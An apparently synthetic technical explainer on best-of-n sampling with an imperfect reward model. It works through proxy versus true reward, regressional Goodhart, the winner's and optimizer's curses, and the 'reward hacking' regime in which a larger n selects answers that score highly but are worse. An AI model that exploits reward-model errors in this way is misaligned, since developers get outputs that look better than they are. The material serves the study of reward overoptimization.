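# Choosing n in Best-of-n Sampling with an Imperfect Reward Model

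## Best-of-n selection and the data it produces

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better text from a language model by generating n answers to the same prompt and keeping only the one that a reward model scores highest. Engineers train the reward model to predict how good people would find an answer. A chat service can do this live and show its user the winner. A developer can also do it in advance, over many thousands of prompts, and train the language model on the winners so that it learns to write such answers at the first attempt. Training on the winners makes the reward model's mistakes more serious, because the language model learns the mistakes and lowering n afterwards won't remove them.

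The method developed within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques that tune a language model towards what people prefer. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early assistant from Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 chat models all used it. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert ranks it among the field's most widely used but least documented tools.

### One round, from prompts to training data

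The developer first picks prompts, most easily from the set used in instruction tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to follow requests by imitating example answers. Lambert warns that reusing all of those prompts can cause some overfitting. The model then writes n answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ, and the reward model scores them all. With 10,000 prompts and n = 16, that means generating and scoring 160,000 answers to keep 10,000. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept answers with the same loss as in instruction tuning, so each update makes the tokens of a kept answer a little more probable. This step uses neither the scores nor the rejected answers, so an answer that won narrowly counts as much as one that won by a wide margin.

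Lambert works through two meanings of "keep the best" using a table of scores for five prompts with four answers each.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Kept: best per prompt | Kept: top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
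| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules yield five training examples. Taking the top five overall raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.78, but it drops prompt 5 and includes prompt 3 twice. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book that this can skew the data towards easy prompts. That makes it a poor choice if the developer most wants the model to improve on hard prompts. Keeping the best answer per prompt also makes n easier to interpret, since every kept answer outscored exactly n − 1 others to the same prompt.

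Lambert suggests a simple control for either rule: fine-tune a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers from the same pool. Some of the gain may come merely from more training on the model's own output. If the model trained on selected answers does no better than the one trained on random answers, the reward model or the candidates are contributing nothing useful on those prompts.

### The name "rejection sampling"

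Most papers on RLHF call this procedure rejection sampling, but statisticians use that name for a different method. In the classical method, one draws a candidate from an easy distribution and accepts it with a probability proportional to the ratio between the target density and the easy one, so that the accepted draws follow the target exactly. Each candidate is accepted or rejected independently of the others. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. Its version of the classical method accepts an answer with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r is the answer's score, r_max is the highest score among the candidates still in play, and β is a number the developer chooses. With β = 0.5, the 0.9 answer to prompt 3 is certain to pass on the first round, the 0.7 answer passes 67% of the time and the 0.3 answer 30% of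 the time. As β shrinks towards zero, only the top answer passes, so best-of-n is the limiting case in which one trusts the reward model completely.

In mathematics and programming, "rejection sampling" often means keeping every answer that passes a check. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still defines rejection-sampling fine-tuning by the highest score, but the *Marathoner* (2026) pipeline for training coding agents kept all 40,820 attempts that passed all their unit tests and discarded the rest. With such a filter, one prompt may supply several training examples or none, and a larger n mainly increases the chance of getting a correct answer to a hard prompt. From here on, best-of-n means selecting the single highest-scoring response to each prompt.

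### How a reward model learns to score

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to score a single answer, so reward models learn from pairs. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and that choice is one training example.

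To turn choices into scores, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The reward model is normally a language model whose output layer engineers have replaced with one that produces a single number, the score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. For each pair, training minimizes −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one.

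The loss depends only on the difference a − b between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every answer to prompt 3 would not change it. A real reward model is a single network that scores answers to all prompts, so its offsets between prompts won't be arbitrary, but this training does not determine them. This is another reason to distrust the top-five-overall rule, which treats a 0.7 on one prompt and a 0.6 on another as if they were on the same scale.

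The reward model's scores are imperfect even among responses to the same prompt, partly because the training data are limited. Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model for summaries on about 93,000 human preferences, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was 73%. Accuracy on dialogue was 70%. Some of this error is unavoidable because annotators disagree, so no model can agree with all of them.

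The labels are noisy too. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a label-checking program over five public preference datasets. It flagged 48% of the labels in SHP, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, the cleanest of the five. These are software estimates, and the high ones probably include honest differences of taste as well as real errors. Random errors tend to cancel over many comparisons, but a reward model will learn any consistent bias in its labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such biases that matter here: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one.

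Reward models can also be less accurate on answers unlike their training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness. A model trained on HelpSteer3 did well on that dataset but was considerably less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their reward models learned from a weaker model's labels, which may make them more brittle than most.

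Picking the best answer from a pool is also harder than judging a pair, because a single bad comparison can lose the right answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that each required one particular style out of four. The best pairwise accuracy was 70%, but the best rate of picking the right answer out of four was only 49%. If the three comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy would give 34%, so the mistakes evidently cluster on certain prompts. Scores were higher on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark with less emphasis on style. The leading reward model averaged 84 out of 100, where guessing among four answers would earn about 25, but it scored 66 on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. Both benchmarks use candidates built to differ in known ways, whereas n samples from one model tend to resemble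 each other, so neither benchmark's figures carry over directly to a real pool.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The score that does the selecting is the proxy reward. The quality the developer actually wants is the true reward, and the two differ by an error:

proxy reward = true reward + error.

Suppose one answer has a true reward of 0.6 and an error of −0.1, and another has a true reward of 0.5 and an error of +0.2. Their proxy scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so best-of-n selects the worse answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, therefore argue for watching a reward model's error on the answers that optimization selects rather than its average error, because those answers are not a random sample.

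Nobody can observe true reward directly, so experiments instead use human judgement, a correctness check, or a second, usually stronger "gold" reward model that plays no part in the selection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test that used a gold model, with 1,000 prompts and up to 405 answers to each. Three reward models each selected answers separately. The one with ordinary Bradley-Terry training gave its selections the highest scores of the three, but the gold model gave those same selections the lowest. A gold model also makes errors, and the test will miss any that it shares with the proxy reward model.

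### Terms for comparing models and their answers

The reference policy is the model that generates the candidates, together with its sampling settings. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term, and here it means a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Changing the sampling settings therefore changes the reference policy, even if the model stays the same.

Sampling temperature is the most important of those settings. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and drawing one. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, these become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Lambert's lecture recommends 0.7 to 1.0 for this kind of work, because selecting among candidates is useful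 only if they differ.

KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers away from the reference policy. It is the average, over selected answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each one, and its unit is the nat. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n gives a simple example. If one keeps drawing until an answer falls in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability, so drawing until an answer is in the best quarter gives a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Under best-of-n, the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

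A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one policy's answer to another's. If two models answer the same 200 prompts and the judge prefers the first model's answer on 124 of them, its win rate is 62%. Two equally good models would each have a win rate near 50%.

Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single sample from it resembles a best-of-n answer. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) show in *BOND* that ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners already does this, because lowering its loss also lowers the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the trained model's distribution. This direction of the divergence penalizes the model heavily for missing answers that best-of-n would return but only lightly for keeping others, so the trained model can end up more spread out than the winners it learned from.

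### From 4 to 16 to 64

Suppose a developer runs this pipeline at n = 4 and has enough compute for n = 16 or 64. Each increase quadruples the compute needed for generation. The average proxy reward of the kept answers will rise, since adding candidates to a pool never lowers its top score. The kept answers will also become more unusual. The chance that a kept answer is in the top 1% of the reference policy's outputs, as ranked by the reward model, is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 4% at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64.

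The effect on true reward depends on what that top 1% consists of. At small n, the evidence suggests modest gains. In *C2* (2026), a rubric-based reward model chose among answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy was 43.9% at n = 4, 46.5% at n = 8 and 47.5% at n = 16. The second doubling added less than half as much as the first, a gain of about two questions on a 198-question test. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a later phase, in which n is large enough to turn up atypical answers that the reward model scores highly for spurious reasons. A developer who sees only the proxy reward cannot tell the two phases apart, because it rises in both. How, then, does raising n from 4 to 16 to 64 improve and degrade the training data?

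## What extra samples add and how much of it is reward-model error

Even if the reward model makes no mistakes, so that proxy reward equals true reward, each extra sample helps less than the one before. The 17th answer helps only if it beats the best of the first 16, and the 65th only if it beats the best of the first 64.

### The gain with a perfect scorer

If the true rewards of a model's answers to one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the true reward of the best of n answers exceeds the mean by σ·m_n on average. Here m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

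We can calculate m_n from the probability F(v) that one draw falls below a value v. The largest of n draws falls below v only if all of them do, which has probability F(v)^n. This gives the distribution of the maximum, and a computer can average over it to get m_n. For n = 2 we can find the average by hand, because the larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal draws, the midpoint averages zero and the distance averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, so m_2 is about 0.56.

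| n | m_n | Added by the latest doubling | Added per extra sample | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.564 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.233 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 0.099 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 0.043 | 2.35 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 0.019 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 0.009 | 2.88 |

Each doubling of n doubles the number of answers to generate and score, but raises the average score of the kept answers by a little less than the previous doubling did. A developer with 10,000 prompts who goes from n = 4 to n = 16 generates another 120,000 answers and raises that average by 0.74σ. Going from n = 16 to n = 64 takes another 480,000 answers and adds 0.58σ. An average gain of 3σ over a single sample takes about 450 samples per prompt, and a gain of 4σ takes more than 18,000.

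The last column is a ceiling that m_n never exceeds. The proof is short. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest draw) is no bigger than the sum of e^(t × draw) over all n draws, and that sum averages n·e^(t²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e^(t·m_n) is no bigger than the average of e^(t × largest draw), so it too is at most n·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

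m_n ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* uses this bound and the fact that m_n approaches it as n grows. Early gains of this kind take few samples, but later ones take very many. In *Whether or Where?*, a study of when best-of-n backfires, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) advise pursuing these gains only when samples take little compute.

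The slow, endless growth comes from the normal distribution, which has no upper limit. When an answer is either right or wrong, a perfect scorer finds a right one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. Researchers report this probability as pass@k. With p = 20%, it is 59% at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16, so increasing n to 64 adds less than three percentage points. With p = 1%, more than half of the possible gain remains after n = 64.

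### The win rate against one fresh sample

Another way to express the gain is to ask how often the selected answer would beat one new answer to the same prompt. No bell curve is needed here. Put the new answer together with the n candidates. All n + 1 came from the same model at the same settings, so each is equally likely to be the best of the lot. The new answer is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected answer wins the rest of the time:

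win rate = n/(n + 1).

That is 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 98.5% at n = 64. Quadrupling the number of samples from 16 to 64 adds 4.5 percentage points.

The argument assumes that no two answers tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that n/(n + 1) is in general an upper limit on the win rate. In one of their examples, a model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the good one almost every time once n is large, but the fresh sample is also good half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate can never pass 75%. Long free-form answers are rarely identical, so the formula should be close for them. For short answers, such as a label or a number, it can be far too high.

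The formula holds for any scorer, provided the same scorer is used for the comparison. Even if a reward model assigned random numbers to answers, the answers it selected would have a 94% win rate under that model at n = 16. A high win rate under the reward model used for selection is therefore no evidence of better answers.

### What error does to the gain

When the reward model makes errors, how much of the gain from extra samples remains depends on the correlation ρ between proxy reward and true reward among answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the two have a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

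Call an answer's true reward X and its proxy reward S, and measure each from its average for the prompt. Their standard deviations are σ and σ_S. Assume that they are jointly normal, so that a scatter plot of the two is an elliptical cloud, densest in the middle. Split the true reward into a part that the score predicts and a remainder:

X = b·S + e, where b = ρσ/σ_S.

Setting b to the covariance of the true reward and the score, divided by the variance of the score, makes e uncorrelated with S. Because e and S are jointly normal, they are then also independent, so the average true reward of answers with score s is b·s.

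Best-of-n looks only at S. Picking the highest score reveals nothing about that answer's e, which still averages zero. The winning score itself averages σ_S·m_n, by the same reasoning as for the perfect scorer. Multiplying by b cancels σ_S:

gain in true reward = (ρσ/σ_S) × σ_S·m_n = ρσ·m_n.

So an imperfect scorer gives a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect one would, at every n. *From Curiosity to Caution* reaches the same result for a simplified reward model that is partly right and partly responding to irrelevant features. The scale of the scores doesn't affect the result, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking, and therefore the selected sample, unchanged.

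If the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, then the score has variance 2, because variances of independent quantities add. Its standard deviation is therefore √2, and ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The promised gain is the winner's score minus the average score, and the delivered gain is the winner's true reward minus the average true reward.

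| n | Gain with a perfect scorer | Promised gain (proxy reward) | Delivered gain (true reward) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

In every row, half of the winner's excess score is reward-model error (the last row is off by 0.01 because of rounding). The error grows with n, and at n = 64 it is more than twice what it is at n = 4. A developer who watches only the scores would see a gain of 0.82 from raising n from 16 to 64, when the answers improved by 0.41.

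The selected answer's win rate against a fresh sample would also be lower if measured by true reward instead of the reward model's scores: about 71% instead of 80% at n = 4, 83% instead of 94% at n = 16, and 90% instead of 98.5% at n = 64.

The delivered gain is 71% of what a perfect scorer would have achieved, which is ρ, and 50% of the rise in score, which is ρ². These fractions are easy to confuse, but ρ² is smaller for any ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5, the developer gets half of the achievable improvement, but three quarters of the rise in score is error.

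Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and "regressional" marks the variety of it that comes from plain noise in the measure. Their version of the formula says that, of any excess in the score, the share that is real equals

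variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

The selected sample's reward-model score is above average partly because its true reward is higher and partly because of reward-model error. On average, the two contribute to the excess in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the excess is real. If the error has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of the excess is real.

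### What ρ might be for a real reward model

Nobody publishes ρ for a reward model. Developers usually publish accuracy, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward does. In the jointly normal model one can convert between the two. The difference in score between two answers and the difference in their true rewards are again jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the chance that both differences have the same sign is

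accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The worked example, with ρ = 0.71, corresponds to an accuracy of 75%, which is close to real figures. Liu and colleagues measured 73% for their summary reward model, which would give a ρ of 0.66, and 70% on dialogue, which would give 0.59. An accuracy of 80% needs a ρ of 0.81, and 90% needs 0.95.

These conversions are rough and could err in either direction. Annotators make mistakes, so a reward model may agree with true reward more often than with their labels. But test pairs, like the benchmark candidates described earlier, are often easier to tell apart than n samples from one model. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on other models' outputs can mislead for this reason.

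By this conversion, a reward model with 70% accuracy gives a gain of 1.04σ at n = 16. Increasing n to 64 raises the gain to 1.38σ. Keeping n = 16 but using a reward model with 80% accuracy raises it to 1.43σ, a slightly larger improvement with a quarter as many samples. A more accurate reward model increases the gain by the same factor at every n, while each extra sample adds less than the one before.

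The spread σ matters as much as the scorer because it affects the gain both directly and through ρ. It measures how much true reward varies among answers to a single prompt, so a wide range of answers across a benchmark is little evidence that σ is large. If σ in the worked example were halved from 1 to 0.5 and the error stayed the same, ρ would fall from 0.71 to 0.45, and the delivered gain at n = 16 would fall from 1.25 to 0.39. When the model always writes much the same answer to a prompt, best-of-n can improve little on a single sample and selects mostly on noise in the scores.

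### The winner's curse

Economists called this overstatement the winner's curse decades before anyone trained a reward model. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published a paper on sealed bidding for drilling rights. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* in AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, their task was to avoid repeating a sale in which the company won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years.

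*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the three engineers' idea. Several companies bid for a tract that holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it. Each has experts estimate its value, and the estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is usually a company whose experts guessed too high. The problem gets worse with more competitors. The engineers remarked that a company may feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel "ill" after beating 50.

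Some of the evidence came from bids in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler also describes an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, who ran 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and similar objects worth $8 each. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. So the winner of an auction can overpay even when the typical bidder underestimates the object's value.

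It is less clear how badly the curse hurt oil companies. One analysis that Thaler cites, of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases, found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, with different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the companies made money, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less. A survey chapter, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, reports that economists hotly debate whether the effect exists. Much of that debate is about whether bidders anticipate the problem and lower their bids. Best-of-n makes no such adjustment, because it takes the top score as it stands.

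Thaler distinguishes a mild winner's curse, in which the prize is worth less than the winner's estimate, from a severe one, in which the winner loses money. The worked example has only the mild kind. The selected answer is worse than its score suggests, but it is still better than an average answer, and better at n = 64 than at n = 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) uses the term for both kinds in best-of-n, including models in which true reward eventually falls.

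### The optimizer's curse

Companies in an oil auction all estimate the value of the same tract, so their estimates differ only because of error, whereas the candidate answers in best-of-n also differ in quality. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this more general situation, in which a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased.

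The proof does not assume a normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in two lines by comparing the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, since otherwise the decision-maker would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

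In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, several options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors. All differences between the estimates are then noise, and the average disappointment is exactly m_n, which is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. They then give three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, in the same units. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures for this second case after finding a mistake in their simulation. At Δ = 0, the average disappointment is 0.85 and the chance of picking the best option is one in three. At Δ = 1, the disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the chance is 73%. At Δ = 2, they are 0.21 and 92%. Real differences between options therefore reduce the average disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported.

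Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the worked example this means halving every score's distance from the average, which removes the overstatement completely. It doesn't improve the selection, because shrinking every score for a prompt by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. Shrinking can change the winner only when the developer knows that some scores are less reliable than others and shrinks those scores more.

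Overstated scores and bad selection are separate losses. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, distinguishes the overestimate of the chosen treatment from regret, the true value lost by not choosing the best one. Regret depends only on which treatment is chosen, not on its estimate. For best-of-n, regret is the difference between the perfect scorer's gain and the delivered gain, (1 − ρ)σ·m_n. In the worked example, it is 0.30 at n = 4, 0.52 at n = 16 and 0.69 at n = 64. Fine-tuning ignores the scores, so an inflated score does not directly harm the training data, but discarding a better answer does. Inflated scores cause harm earlier, when a developer uses them to decide whether a larger n is worth the extra compute.

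### Errors that answers have in common

So far every answer has had its own independent error. Real errors come in at least two other forms, with opposite effects.

Some reward-model errors shift the scores of all n answers to a prompt equally, so they don't change which answer best-of-n picks. If the reward model scores everything about tax law half a point too high, every answer to a tax question gains half a point and the same one wins. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time, because the decision-maker takes an overestimated option whenever there is one. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overstatement is zero.

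Other errors are shared by answers of the same kind. A reward model biased toward length scores long answers too high and short ones too low. The candidates for a prompt usually include both, so selection favours the long ones. Gao and colleagues describe how this bias can arise: informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no more informative.

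This error enters the formula for the gain like any other. In the worked example, if half of the error variance comes from length, which is unrelated to true reward on these prompts, and the other half is random, ρ and the delivered gain stay the same, but the selected answers are longer. The correlation between length and score is 0.5, so by the same derivation as before, the selected answer is longer than average by 0.5·m_n standard deviations of length. If answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the selected answers average 231 words at n = 4, 253 at n = 16 and 270 at n = 64.

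For training data, this bias toward length is worse than random error of the same size. Random error favours different irrelevant quirks on different prompts, so over 10,000 prompts the language model learns little from it. The length bias pushes the same way on every prompt, so fine-tuning will teach the model to write longer answers. A larger n will strengthen the effect, because each new long answer gets the same undeserved bonus. A developer can check for the bias by comparing the kept answers with randomly chosen ones from the same pool on length, formatting and any other feature the reward model might overrate.

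### Why true reward never falls in this model

In the formula ρσ·m_n, a larger n always gives a better answer on average as long as ρ is above zero, however noisy the reward model is. The only reason to limit n is then the compute that extra samples take.

Even where extra samples do no harm, their cost can justify quite a small n. Suppose a developer draws another sample per prompt only if it raises true reward by at least 0.02σ. With a perfect scorer, the last sample to meet that standard is the 22nd. With ρ = 0.71 it is the 16th, and with ρ half that size it is the 9th. The noisier the reward model, the fewer samples are worth drawing, because each one adds less true reward.

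The absence of a peak is a consequence of the assumptions. One is that the errors are normal. Very large normal errors are so rare that an extremely high score is still better explained by a good answer with a moderately lucky error than by a poor answer with an enormous one. Gui and colleagues show that the true rewards themselves need not be normal for this. If the error is normal and independent of true reward, then average true reward rises with the score at a rate equal to

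variance of true reward among answers with that score / variance of error.

Neither variance can be negative, so the rate can't be either. In the worked example, it is one half at every score. The result also holds for any independent error whose distribution is log-concave, which roughly means that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. The formula for the exact gain, ρσ·m_n, requires joint normality.

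The other assumption is that the correlation is constant. The derivation used the same straight line, X = b·S + e, for every answer, with remainders equally spread at every score. The reward model must therefore be as informative about the strangest high-scoring answer in a pool of 64 as about an ordinary one, and no more erratic on bad answers than on good ones. A correlation measured over a whole pool can't confirm this, because nearly all the answers in it are ordinary. If errors have heavier tails, or vary more on poor answers, true reward can fall as n rises. Gao and colleagues saw it fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or something besides noise was involved.

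## When a larger n makes the selected answer worse

Raising n moves the selected answer toward the top of the reward model's ranking. This lowers true reward only if the answers at the very top are worse, on average, than those a little further down. That can happen even when the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly, and it need not happen when the model is noisy throughout its range, as the formula ρσ·m_n showed.

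### True reward at each score percentile

Rank every answer the reference policy might give to a prompt by its reward-model score. Let u be an answer's percentile, written as a fraction, so that an answer at u = 0.95 outscores 95% of the others. Let g(u) be the average true reward of answers at that percentile. As in the calculation of m_n, the winner's percentile is below u with probability u^n. It therefore has density n·u^(n−1), and the winner's expected true reward is

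f(n) = ∫ g(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

At n = 1, the selected answer is equally likely to come from any reward percentile, while at n = 64 it comes from the top 5% of answers 96% of the time. Increasing n only shifts probability toward higher percentiles, so if g never falls as u rises, f never falls as n rises.

Going from n = 1 to n = 2 changes f by twice the covariance between true reward and score percentile, so the second sample helps whenever the two are positively correlated across the whole pool. That correlation is a poor predictor of f at n = 64, because f then depends on the top-scoring few percent of answers, which barely affect the correlation.

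Suppose g(u) = u − 0.6u². True reward then rises until u = 0.83 and declines a little after that. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so

f(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.6·n/(n + 2).

The true reward peaks at 0.409, with n = 9 and n = 10 exactly tied, and is still 0.402 at n = 100. A developer who sets n ten times too high wastes a lot of compute but loses less than 2% of the true reward.

Suppose instead that score and true reward agree perfectly up to the 99th percentile, so that g(u) = u, but the top 1% of answers have a true reward of 0. Then f(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1), which also peaks at n = 9 and 10.

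| n | True reward, gentle decline at the top | True reward, worthless top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.761 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.814 |
| 16 | 0.408 | 0.793 |
| 64 | 0.403 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.402 | 0.359 |

The two cases have the same turning point, but in the second, best-of-64 loses more than a third of the peak value and best-of-100 is worse than a single sample. To judge the risk of a larger n, a developer needs to know both where quality starts to drop and how steeply it drops from there.

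### When there is only one peak

Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward f either moves in only one direction as n grows or has a single peak or trough. The condition "any bounded true reward" is too broad. With g(u) = u − 1.6u² + 0.79u³, for example, f peaks at n = 3, falls to a low at n = 9 and then rises above its earlier peak.

The theorem does hold if g changes direction at most once. Suppose g rises and then falls. Then it crosses any level c at most twice, first going up and then going down. Best-of-n averages g with weights that shift steadily towards higher percentiles as n grows, and a theorem of Samuel Karlin shows that this kind of averaging cannot add crossings. So f also crosses each level at most twice, in the same order, and can have only one peak.

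Khalaf and colleagues then list four patterns, according to the slope of g at the two ends of the score range.

| True reward among the lowest scores | True reward among the highest scores | Effect of raising n | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises with score | rises with score | keeps improving | monotonic improvement |
| rises with score | falls with score | improves, then worsens | reward hacking |
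| falls with score | rises with score | worsens, then improves | reward grokking |
| falls with score | falls with score | worsens throughout | immediate decline |

The slope at the low end is only a rough guide to the effect of increasing n, because it describes what happens near n = 0, and a developer must draw at least one sample. With g(u) = u − u², true reward rises with score among the lowest-scoring answers, but a second sample leaves the selected answer's expected true reward unchanged and a third lowers it.

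They also constructed a case of reward hacking. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They defined the true reward as equal to the score, except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the score rose. As n grew, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. Even when only the top 5% of answers were affected, a softer selection rule beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from n ≈ 50 onwards. Because they chose the error themselves, the test confirms that such an error can make a larger n worse, but it doesn't measure how often real reward models have one.

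### Correct answers compete with incorrect ones

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) offer an explanation for why the highest-scoring answers can be bad on tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds on such a task only if the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one, so they compare the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers.

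For small n, whether the selected answer improves depends on how typical answers score. Let p be the chance that one answer is correct, and q the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both answers are correct, or if only one is correct and it scores higher, which has total probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q. This exceeds p exactly when q is above one half. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed, q is above one half exactly when correct answers have the higher mean score.

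For large n, the contest depends on the extremes. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones μ_w and σ_w. The highest of many normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The top correct score is therefore about μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n), and the top incorrect score is about μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n). If the incorrect scores are more spread out, they eventually win, however far behind they start. Setting the two expressions equal gives

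√(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

For a mean gap of 1 and a difference in spread of 0.5, n* = e², or about 7. With the same gap, n* is about 259 if the difference in spread is 0.3, and about 270,000 if it is 0.2. Because of the exponential, small errors in the four estimates can change n* by a large factor.

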